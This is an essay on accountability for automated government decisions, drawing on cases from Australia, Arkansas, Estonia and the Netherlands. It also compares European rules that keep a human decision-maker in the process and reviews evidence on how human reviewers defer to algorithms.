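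In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court held by two votes to one that a letter from the tax office was not a decision. The majority reasoned that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the letter expressed a conclusion nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies handed more of their decisions to machines, and that an authority should not be able to disown what any reader of its letter would take for a decision. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

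Zeidler and Bull had the same argument sixty years earlier. The Australian majority looked for an intention formed by one official and found none. On Bull's view, the tax office had adopted the template beforehand and so had to stand by what it printed.

Hogan-Doran reports that in 2014 the Australian judge Melissa Perry asked who the decision-maker is when software decides: the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer. Perry wanted Parliament to authorise automated decision systems expressly. The Migration Act already did, and it treats an approved program's output as the minister's decision. *Pintarich* shows what can happen where no such rule applies.

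The case supports only limited conclusions. No software interpreted a vague legal term, and the facts were odd, because a person had started the process and the system had printed more than he intended. A taxpayer who wins an interest waiver by clerical accident is also not the most sympathetic victim. But Australian courts mostly review "decisions", so if a decision requires somebody's mental process, an agency could argue that a fully automated refusal is not one, and the person refused might have nothing to challenge. This case differs from the other four, in which officials failed to answer for a decision, because the court held that no decision had been made.

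### Arkansas: hours of care that nobody could explain

Arkansas pays, through Medicaid, for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. Then the state's Department of Human Services brought in an algorithm. A nurse still visited and went through a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to sort the person into a group with a fixed number of weekly hours.

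Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32. The people who sued in state court had lost 43% of their hours on average, although their needs had not changed.

The vague legal term here is "need," and the algorithm roughly treated people with similar answers as needing the same amount of help. Responsibility for this interpretation was divided. Researchers at interRAI, an international network that develops such assessments, had designed the groups, a software company had written the program, and the department had bought it and applied it to home care. The nurses told clients that the computer had done it, according to the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, and they did in fact have no say.

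The department argued that the algorithm treated everyone alike, whereas different nurses had given similar people different hours. This is a serious argument, and Tasioulas meets the same one in the asylum figures. But a consistent method can still give people the wrong hours, and the department could not say whether this one did. In federal court, its witnesses could not readily explain how the system had arrived at a particular person's hours. Working through the calculation showed that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

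The federal judge ordered the state to give proper explanations before cutting anyone's care. The state courts objected instead that the department had adopted the method without telling the public about it and inviting comments, a defect similar to the one Citron had described ten years before. In 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with a list of standard times for particular tasks.

Arkansas comes closest of the five to a real gap. Lind could have looked up the 12-month rule, but neither an Arkansas nurse nor her managers could have worked out the grouping from her questionnaire. The managers had bought a reading of the law that they could not check. Still, the algorithm was a set of written rules, and its designer could explain it once the lawsuit brought him in. The department could have asked him before it cut anyone's hours, but it did not look for someone who could explain the algorithm,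 so the responsibility gap lasted about two years.

### Estonia: the forest the system did not know was special

Anyone who wants to cut trees in Estonia needs a permit from the Environmental Board, which issues tens of thousands a year. An expert system can grant one within seconds. In *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, Pilving describes the Päraküla case. It came before the Supreme Court chamber that he chairs, so his account of the judgment is authoritative but not detached.

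The forest lay in a green network, an area that local planners set aside to keep habitats connected. The municipality had marked the area without setting conditions for protecting it. This could mean that the plan imposed no limits, or that it left the Board broad discretion to work out, plot by plot, what the network needed. The system in effect applied the first reading, because its builders had not programmed it to consider green networks. Probably nobody chose that reading. It resulted from a missing field, as in the Florida case, where the menu had no entry for a grandmother.

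In 2023 the court held the permits unlawful. By Pilving's account, the chamber held an algorithm's decisions to the same general principles of administrative procedure as other administrative acts. The system must comply with the law, and its data must be correct and up to date. An authority may automate standard discretionary decisions, but an official has to decide complex or atypical cases.

This is nearly the reverse of *Pintarich*. The permits were the Board's, and the Estonian judges set them aside because the permits left out something the Board had to consider. The judges did not need to find anyone's mental process or identify the programmer responsible for the omission. The Board could not defend the permits by saying that the system had decided.

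The last requirement will be harder to apply because someone or something must first identify a case as atypical, and the software did not distinguish a plot in a green network from any other. An official with a map might have noticed the difference, but perhaps not with tens of thousands of applications to process.

The same court was more lenient about a web form. Mr Tammer wanted to renew his weapons permit, but the police portal rejected any application without a psychiatrist's certificate, and the waiting list for psychiatrists was long. Estonian law requires authorities to accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for the missing papers. The court excused his late application, but the majority did not call the portal's design unlawful, so the next applicant without a certificate could be rejected in the same way. The dissent would have required such portals to accept incomplete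 applications and help people correct them.

### The Dutch childcare scandal: a harsh law and a suspicious machine

People who warn about algorithms in government often begin with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax service wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, ruining many of them financially. This case fits the warning least well, because only one of the two things that went wrong involved software.

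The first was the tax service's reading of the law. The state paid part of the cost of childcare and parents had to pay the rest. The tax service held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing for that year. Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the benefit covered 10,000, and the parent could show that she had paid 1,500 of her 2,000. A proportional benefit would be 10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000, or about 9,583 euros. She should then repay 417 euros, but the tax service would have demanded all 10,000.

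The statutes did not clearly require this. People in the tax service and its ministry chose this reading in a political climate that was very hard on fraud, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years. On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law had allowed a proportionate calculation. It later published a critical review of its own role.

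Officials said the law left them no choice and could cite court judgments, which was a more effective excuse than blaming a computer. The court had deferred to what it took to be a strict text. A parent who asked why she owed 10,000 euros got a clear answer with a legal source. The answer was wrong, but people defended the reading of the law behind it.

The tax service, too, had received an internal warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

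From 2013 the Dutch tax service used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax service 2.75 million euros. According to Amnesty International's investigation, the official who opened a flagged file saw the score but not the reasons for it. So a parent who asked why her application had been selected might find nobody who knew, and the statute did not explain it either.

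The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, and the interpretation of the law determined how much they had to repay. People also made some of the selections. In the group that first drew public attention, some 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven, a team of investigators had targeted the agency and stopped the parents' benefits. Without the model, fewer parents with foreign nationality might have come under suspicion, but those who did would still have had to repay everything over a missing 500 euros. With the model and a proportionate repayment rule, there would still have been discrimination, which is bad in itself, but much less financial ruin.

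*Unprecedented injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the administration. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, kept his job after the election two months later. Prosecutors had already declined to open a criminal case against the tax service.

### Taking the computer away

Robodebt's misreading of the law persisted even when staff did part of the work by hand. From July 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff applied averaged tax data themselves, and in 2017 it put a manual step back before each averaged calculation. Automation added volume. Averaging by hand over 20,000 files a year would never have yielded a billion dollars, and without the billion few people would have had a reason to hide a legal opinion. People did the evading, and when they had to defend themselves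 they mostly cited established practice. Any of several people could have changed the coded rules, which the royal commission described as extremely rigid and certain to stay in place until a human changed them, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* relates.

In the Dutch case, the interpretation of the law did not depend on a computer. But the risk model left officials unable to explain their suspicions, so the technology was a cause of that part of the scandal.

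The main cause in Arkansas was that the department could no longer explain its decisions. Before 2016, the nurse who set the hours of care could give her reasons, good or bad, but afterwards nobody in the department could. Managers made a human choice to buy the system without understanding it, as Loi and Spielkamp would insist, but the department's later inability to explain the decisions was real. Estonia had a similar blind spot, caused by an omission, but it did little lasting harm to answerability because the court held the Board to the rules that bind any official.

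*Pintarich* is the hardest case to classify because the evasion depended more on the law's concept of a decision than on the machine. A clerk could have sent the wrong printed form, and a court might have treated it the same way. But with templates and bulk mailing, government routinely sends letters that nobody has thought about, and the majority's test gives an agency a legal ground for disowning them.

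These cases also all came to light through a lawsuit, a tribunal or a parliamentary inquiry, so we can infer little from them about how often software misinterprets the law unnoticed. The people Robodebt reached were told of a debt they could dispute, but someone whose benefit is 30 euros a month too low because of somebody's interpretation of "household" may never find out that there was anything to question.

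## Rules that keep a human decision-maker, 2017 to 2026

While these cases were under way, European legislators and courts were writing rules to keep a person somewhere in the procedure. Some rules keep software away from cases that need judgement. Others forbid software to decide alone, or let the affected person ask for a human to step in afterwards. Few of them mention interpretation, so it takes a close reading to tell whether anyone would have to defend to Marta the reading of "household" that ended her supplement.

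### Germany: discretion stays with people, vague terms need not

Since January 2017, section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the authority's freedom to apply a vague legal term without a court substituting its own view. German law grants one in a few areas, such as exam marks and appraisals of civil servants, where a judge cannot repeat the exam or the year of work. Most vague terms carry no such margin, so a German court would, for example, decide for itself what "household" means and annul the decision if the office had misread the term.

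Section 35a is therefore much narrower than the ban on automated interpretation it appears to be. It would reserve the decision to waive Marta's 600 euros for Lind, because that decision is discretionary, but it would not reserve the interpretation of "household" for her. One defence is that a court can fully correct the interpretation, but that only helps people who sue.

Germany has a separate, more loosely worded provision for benefits. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allows full automation where there is "no occasion" for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. On German tax returns, filling in a free-text field sends the return to an official. Marta could use such a field to explain that Piotr buys his own food, and her case would presumably go to Lind. But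 she would have to guess that food matters, since the program's questions are only about addresses.

Hungary has a similar rule. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, report that Hungarian authorities may automate a decision that requires no deliberation and involves no party with opposing interests. The authority then has 24 hours to decide, compared with 60 days in a full procedure. A dissatisfied applicant has five days to ask for the full procedure, in which the authority examines the application again.

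Limits of this kind still let machines decide easy cases, and people in those cases can also be left without an explanation. *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, by Conticelli, discusses a hypothetical based on events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner applies on a government platform for a bonus to cover her pandemic losses. The platform displays a page saying that she does not qualify, and locks the application. Nobody hears her side, and the page gives no reasons. When she asks the office, it tells her that the page was the formal refusal. The authority had fixed the criteria in advance, so a ban on automating discretion, such as those Conticelli reports from Catalonia and Andalusia, might well not help her. She may have made a typing mistake, or the platform may have misread a criterion, and she cannot find out which.

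### Finland: the objection to a nominal culprit

Finnish authorities had been automating tax and social insurance decisions for years before parliament passed a general law on the practice. The difficulty was section 118 of the constitution, which makes each official individually liable, including under criminal law, for the lawfulness of their official acts. When a decision is automated, no official has acted, so it is unclear to whom the section applies.

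Finland has no constitutional court, and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee checks bills instead. In 2018 the committee examined a bill that would have let the immigration service automate some decisions. It said the bill could pass by the ordinary procedure only if the provisions on automation were made clearer, and it pointed out problems with the bill's reasoning on official liability. The committee recalled these points in its opinion on the revised version, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 7/2019 rd* (2019). The government had proposed to make the manager of the service liable for whatever the system decided. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the committee considered this formal and artificial.

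The tax administration had a similar arrangement, in which "process owners" were liable for automated decisions. The Parliamentary Ombudsman considered that this too failed to meet the constitution's requirements. According to Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu's Finnish chapter in a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, she also held the decisions illegal because no statute authorised them.

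The objection is sound. A manager can sign a hundred thousand decisions without reading any of the program or the files. If a court punished her for one of them, it would be punishing her for holding her post. Marta would have someone to blame, but still nobody who could explain the 12-month rule.

### Finland: whose name is on the rule

The Finnish amendment that followed, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), took effect on 1 May 2023. It lets an authority automate a matter if nothing in it requires "case-by-case consideration", or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Lind could therefore decide whether Piotr counts and leave the calculation and the letter to the software. The decision must also follow processing rules that a person has written in advance, based on the law and prior consideration. This requirement excludes machine learning from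 fully automated decisions. Mäntylä and colleagues contrast this with the German section, which leaves room for systems that learn from data.

Responsibility comes in through a companion Act on information management, whose text is in Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd*, the parliament's formal reply to the government. It attaches liability to the work that particular people do. For each automated procedure, the authority must:

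- record how it has divided the duties among named people;
- document the processing rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, with the date of approval and the name of the person who approved them and whose job was to check this;
- appoint someone responsible for testing the procedure before launch and after changes, and someone responsible for monitoring quality and handling errors;
- issue a formal decision to introduce the procedure, which states the legal provisions applied and who took the decision, and publish it on its website.

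The authority must also be able to show, for at least five years after each decision, which rules the software applied and at what stages a person took part. Citron found that the Colorado system kept no such record.

These duties carry criminal liability. Many people who build government software are employees without civil servant status, so the Act extends official liability to them when they carry out these tasks, except for the penalty of dismissal from office. The extension covers the authority's own employees but not normally a contractor's programmers, so the approver inside the office has to answer for the contractor's work. Mäntylä and colleagues report that the drafters also wanted officials to be certain which legal duties are theirs.

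This would work fairly well in Marta's case. Someone would have signed the 12-month rule as a lawful reading of "household" and could be prosecuted for neglecting to check that it was. It might also have made Robodebt harder to hide, because an Australian official would have had to publish the claim that section 1068-G8 allowed averaging, and any welfare lawyer could have checked it.

The weakest point is the test for what an authority may automate. Someone at the authority must first decide whether "household" needs case-by-case consideration. Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu call this "meta-consideration" and point out that it itself involves discretion. Once the office adopts the 12-month rule, it can apply the rule mechanically and say that nothing is left to consider. The board that oversees these procedures can look into such choices but has very limited power to issue binding orders,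 and the drafters dropped some of the powers they had planned to give it.

Marta might also be surprised that her letter gives a link instead of the name of someone to contact. Finnish decisions normally name a person who can give further information, but the 2023 amendment removes that requirement for automated ones. The letter must tell her that the decision was automated and where to find the decision to introduce the system. To reach a person, she would request a review, which is free and which the authority may not automate.

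Tax and customs have looser rules. A separate law lets those authorities automate some of the reviews too, and it passed with 27 expert hearings, compared with more than 60 for the general law. Neither law covers software that only advises an official. An office could show Lind the learned score of 0.69 and have her press "approve", and none of these naming duties would apply. The Finnish justice ministry (Oikeusministeriö) has since set up a project, *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), to study the legal conditions for using AI in administrative procedure. It runs until the end of 2027.

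### Italy: the machine may not decide alone

Italian administrative courts were more welcoming. Conticelli notes that they see algorithms as improving efficiency, and so as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, set out its conditions for using them in two 2019 judgments. Both concerned schoolteachers whom the education ministry had assigned to posts by algorithm after a national reform. Some were sent to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had asked for, and nobody could work out why.

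In judgment 2270, of April, the court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people make and the machine only applies. The authority must therefore balance the interests beforehand, and a judge may examine the rule as fully as any other. The court also held that the algorithm may not leave room for discretion when it runs, so the authority must provide a definite solution for every possible case, however unlikely. Pilving and Mikiver would doubt that anyone can do this.

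Judgment 8472, of December, allowed wider use of algorithms but set stricter conditions. The court saw no reason in principle to limit them to decisions without discretion. It required that people be able to know how the algorithm works, that it not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis for the decision. The procedure must therefore include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision. The decision must also be attributable to the body that holds the power, and that body must be able to check the algorithm's logic. This last requirement covers interpretation fairly well, because an office that could not explain the 12-month rule could hardly claim to have checked it.

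A year earlier, France's Constitutional Council took a related position. Mäntylä and colleagues report that it ruled out AI systems that operate without human control. Whoever is responsible for the system must be able to explain the process in terms the individual can understand.

Under Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence, public administrations may use AI only as an instrument and a support. They must respect the decision-making power of the person, who "remains solely responsible" for the measures and procedures in which that person has used it. This closes the gap on paper, because someone is always responsible. But that person may be a clerk like Lind. If a language model drafts a refusal based on a strained reading of "household", and she signs it after four minutes because she has sixty more to get through that day, the statute makes her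 responsible. Its wording applies less directly to the agency head who bought the model and set her workload. Article 14 therefore risks making a clerk answer for readings she had no time to examine, a problem similar to the one the Finnish committee saw in making a manager answer for decisions she never saw.

Article 15 of the same law is the only provision discussed here that expressly reserves interpretation for a human. When courts use AI, the judge keeps "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", the assessment of facts and evidence, and the ruling itself. The article on public administration does not include the same words, although authorities apply far more law to far more people than judges do.

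### A right to ask for a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives everyone the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "including" seems to extend the right beyond the profiling that the 1995 Directive covered, so the right probably applies to the 12-month rule.

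The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention and a chance to state one's view and contest the decision. Where the basis is a statute, as it usually is for a public authority, Article 22 requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. The preamble lists human intervention among these measures, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. How easily a pensioner can get a person to look at her case therefore depends largely on her country's legislation. While Finland was drafting its legislation, Koivisto asked whether a citizen could refuse automation from the start. Finland's answer was in effect no, since a person can ask for human review only after the program has decided.

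The word "solely" gave authorities and companies an easy loophole, which the EU Court of Justice narrowed on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to the customer, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not have the information.

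Lind and her contractor are in much the same position. The judgment concerned contracts with banks, but its reasoning would fit a benefit office that receives a score of 0.69 from a vendor and nearly always follows it. The automated decision would then take place when the vendor's system produces the score, and Article 22 would still cover it despite Lind's click. It is still an open question how much she must think for herself before the office no longer counts as drawing strongly on the score, as it was when the Commission discussed the point in 1992.

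In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR to list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of declaring a right against them. Companies would no longer have to show that a human could not have made the same contractual decision. The proposal would change less for public authorities, because automated decisions authorised by statute would still need suitable safeguards.

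The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that generally allow significant automated decisions and restrict them mainly where they use sensitive data, such as data about health. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and enable them to "obtain human intervention". The "meaningful" test is better than the word "solely" at covering decisions that a clerk approves with only a click, but a minister may define meaningful involvement by regulation, so a government could count its own officials' clicks as meaningful.

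None of these provisions mentions interpretation. A person who intervenes under Article 22 could check that the register has the right address for Piotr, confirm that 22 months is more than 12, and send Marta the same answer. Whether the reviewer must, or even may, reconsider how the law was interpreted depends on her authority within the office. The next section covers how often reviewers change outcomes.

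### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, but does not require a person to decide each case. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires an authority that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision in each case for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where as a rule two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

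The Act's scope and timing limit what it can do for Marta. It covers only artificial intelligence, and its preamble excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined. It therefore covers the learned score but not the 12-month rule, and very probably not a simple calculation like Robodebt's, although both rest on a wrong reading of the law. An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those in benefit offices, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

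The high-risk list mentions interpretation once, for systems that help judges in "researching and interpreting facts and the law". As in Italy, the legislature associated interpretation with courts. A system that an office uses to apply the word "household" is on the list because it deals with benefits, not because it interprets the law.

### Should anyone have a right to a human decision?

Dorothea Mund put the claim in constitutional terms in a 2020 German essay whose title translates as "The right to a human decision". Germany's constitution protects human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court has long held that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. On this view, the state comes close to doing so when a program sorts people without anyone considering them, even if the result is correct. A practical argument is that an official can notice when a case differs from those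 the rule-makers had in mind, and can be persuaded. Tasioulas's point about answerability supports the same conclusion.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the claim in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and rejected it as a general right. He considered four grounds for it:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons;
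- the demand for individual treatment;
- harmful side effects on others.

He thinks none of these arguments supports a human decision in every field, and that some point the other way. If a well-made system errs less often than officials do, a right to a decision by an official would lead to more mistakes. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", and would base the limits of automation on what predictive tools can technically do.

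In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Alicia Lai make a stronger, more careful version of Langford's argument about human black boxes. They argue that human decision-making is itself a kind of algorithm, and a poor one in many respects. Officials tire, forget and hold prejudices, and committees fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai conclude that government should compare human and machine decision-making for each task and use the better one. They also set conditions for using machine learning, including a clear goal and suitable data.

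The accuracy argument is weaker against a right to ask for a human than against a rule that humans decide everything. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year. Its program would get 4% wrong, or 4,000 claims, and its officials 10%, or 10,000. If 3,000 of the 4,000 wrongly treated people ask for an official, and officials correct nine in ten of those decisions, that removes 2,700 errors. If another 2,000 people ask although the program was correct, officials will get 200 of those wrong. The total is 1,500 errors, fewer than either the program or the officials would make alone. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on people knowing when to ask and on officials looking at the case afresh. But officials who are less accurate on average can still reduce the total number of errors.

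Interpretation raises a deeper problem for Huq and Coglianese. Developers can calibrate a system that predicts loan repayment by checking whether borrowers repay, but no later event will show whether Piotr was a member of Marta's household. The only available check is what officials and courts have decided, and if they misread the statute, a perfectly calibrated system will misread it the same way. Coglianese's own condition, a clear goal, is not met where people disagree about what the law requires. Their arguments are strong for forecasts and settled rules, but much weaker for choosing between readings of a statute.

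That still does not establish a right to a human decision in each case. If the choice among readings of the law is the part that needs a person, Marta might be better served by an official who has to defend the 12-month rule than by one who applies it to her kindly. The Finnish approach provides an official who must defend the rule more directly than Article 22 does. The personal kind of answer that Tasioulas values would need both.

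### Australia, New Zealand and Estonia

Australia has relied mainly on laws that treat automated decisions as official ones. The Migration Act does this, as does section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, under which a decision by an approved computer program counts as "made by the Secretary", the head of the department. This establishes that a decision exists, but it does not require anyone to justify the program's interpretation of the law. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025.

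In April 2026 New Zealand's Law Commission (2026) announced a review at the justice minister's request, and noted that the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject.

Estonia uses a lot of automation but has no general rule on it. According to Nyman-Metcalf's *Estonia* (2026), the power to automate comes from the statutes on each field. The unemployment insurance fund, for example, has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. Courts hold the authority responsible. In a 2023 case about placing pupils in schools, the Tallinn Administrative Court reasoned that whoever orders a program sets its parameters and must answer for them, so an authority that describes the task wrongly has to correct the wrong result. This reasoning is close to Bull's 1964 view, and it covers a misreading of the law written into the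 code as well as a wrong number.

The government's bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act would create a general permission broader than Germany's or Finland's. The University of Tartu's law faculty also objected that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights. Parliament's constitutional committee was preparing the second reading on 4 June 2026, according to its minutes (Riigikogu, *PÕSK protokoll nr 171*, 2026).

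In November 2026 the Estonian parliament adopted a much stricter rule for private companies. The Platform Work Act, which carries out an EU directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a courier's or driver's account, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. The worker can also demand a human review, and the platform has 14 days to respond. The government's bill would give someone in Marta's position a human decision only if she objected.

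The table compares the main rules. In the last column, "interpretation" means choosing how to read a term such as "household".

| Rule | Trigger | Who answers | Is interpretation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a (2017) | An authority fully automates an administrative act | The authority; no named person | Only where the authority has a margin of assessment |
| Finland, 2023 Acts | An authority fully automates a decision | The people who approved, tested, monitored and introduced the procedure; a human on review | Yes, through the approver; the authority itself judges which terms need case-by-case consideration |
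| Italy, Council of State (2019) | An authority uses an algorithm to decide | The body that holds the power, with a person able to refute the output | Yes, courts can fully examine the coded rule |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 14 (2025) | An administration uses AI in a procedure | The person who decides, alone | Only by implication; Article 15 reserves interpretation expressly, but for judges |
| GDPR, Article 22, with SCHUFA (2023) | A solely automated decision, or a score on which the recipient draws strongly | The organisation in control of the data; a human where Article 22 or national law provides one | Not mentioned |
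| United Kingdom, 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation in control of the data; a human on request | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk AI system; for benefits, from December 2027 | The overseer whom the authority assigns | Only as a reason to list court tools as high-risk; rules written by people fall outside |
| Estonia, bill before parliament in June 2026 | An authority chooses to automate | The authority; an official if the person objects | Yes, as something the authority may automate |

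## Whether human reviewers take responsibility back

Laws that require an official to review a program's decisions about citizens assume that the official can tell when the program is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared that assumption with the evidence. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills from around the world, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score defendants or families for risk. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the computer's result. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the word.

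Green found the documents by searching recent bills, academic articles and news stories, so his proportions may not hold for the world's laws, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He claims that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and moving the blame for errors to front-line staff.

Green illustrates the false sense of safety with a 2016 Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. COMPAS, a commercial program, scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The state's supreme court let judges consult it when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no use if it is not allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, he argues,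 the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

### The nearest human takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the operator of an automated system its "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and bought it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot switched off and returned control to pilots who had little time to understand why.

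Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who complained of "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not chosen the system.

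These are selected stories, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame. But the idea probably fits interpretation even better than policing, because the detective could have compared two photographs, whereas Lind cannot see the reading of "household" that she approves.

### How often officials change the result

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" with a program that used 24 questions. The program took eight answers from the office's records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Roughly a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of nearly all regular support. The counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification, and saw a warning that the system recorded every change.

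In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from ministry figures that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had made a change at least once, so many of them knew how. The researchers attribute the low figure partly to having to justify each change, which took time and could attract the ministry's attention. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

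A low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that review failed, because the number of changes needed depends on how often the program was wrong. The ministry's figure is compatible with error rates of both 1% and 10%. Suppose counsellors changed 580 of 100,000 profiles. If the program misjudged 1% of people, the changes could have corrected more than half of its 1,000 errors. If it misjudged 10%, at least 9,420 of its 10,000 errors remained.

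The figure also leaves out what counsellors did before the program calculated anything. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. For homeless clients, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought the lack of an address put employers off, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" when she thought the problem was hygiene. Counsellors could also make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes how staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it.

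This is the field evidence closest to legal interpretation. A counsellor who counts homelessness as "too much competition" is deciding what that category means for the person in front of her. But the file then contains an answer never given by the person, who never sees the list of answers and cannot appeal the profile. The counsellors kept some power to interpret, but nobody could ask them to defend how they used it. The Colorado caseworkers who entered fictitious data were in a similar position.

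Polish counsellors had no say in the choices built into the program. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies and backstage decisions in its development. The legislation specified little beyond the use of three profiles, and the ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers following its recommendations in 95% of cases. They departed from it more than eight times as often as the Polish rate, but the EDPS still questions whether so much agreement reflects independent judgement. An officer can compare VioGén's forecast with what the victim has told him. Lind can check the 12-month rule only by going back to the statute, so the Spanish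 figure is less informative about interpretation than the Polish one.

### Deferring to the machine, and overruling it badly

Experiments can measure how often people catch a computer's errors, because the researchers know when it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply, whatever their experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and they made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

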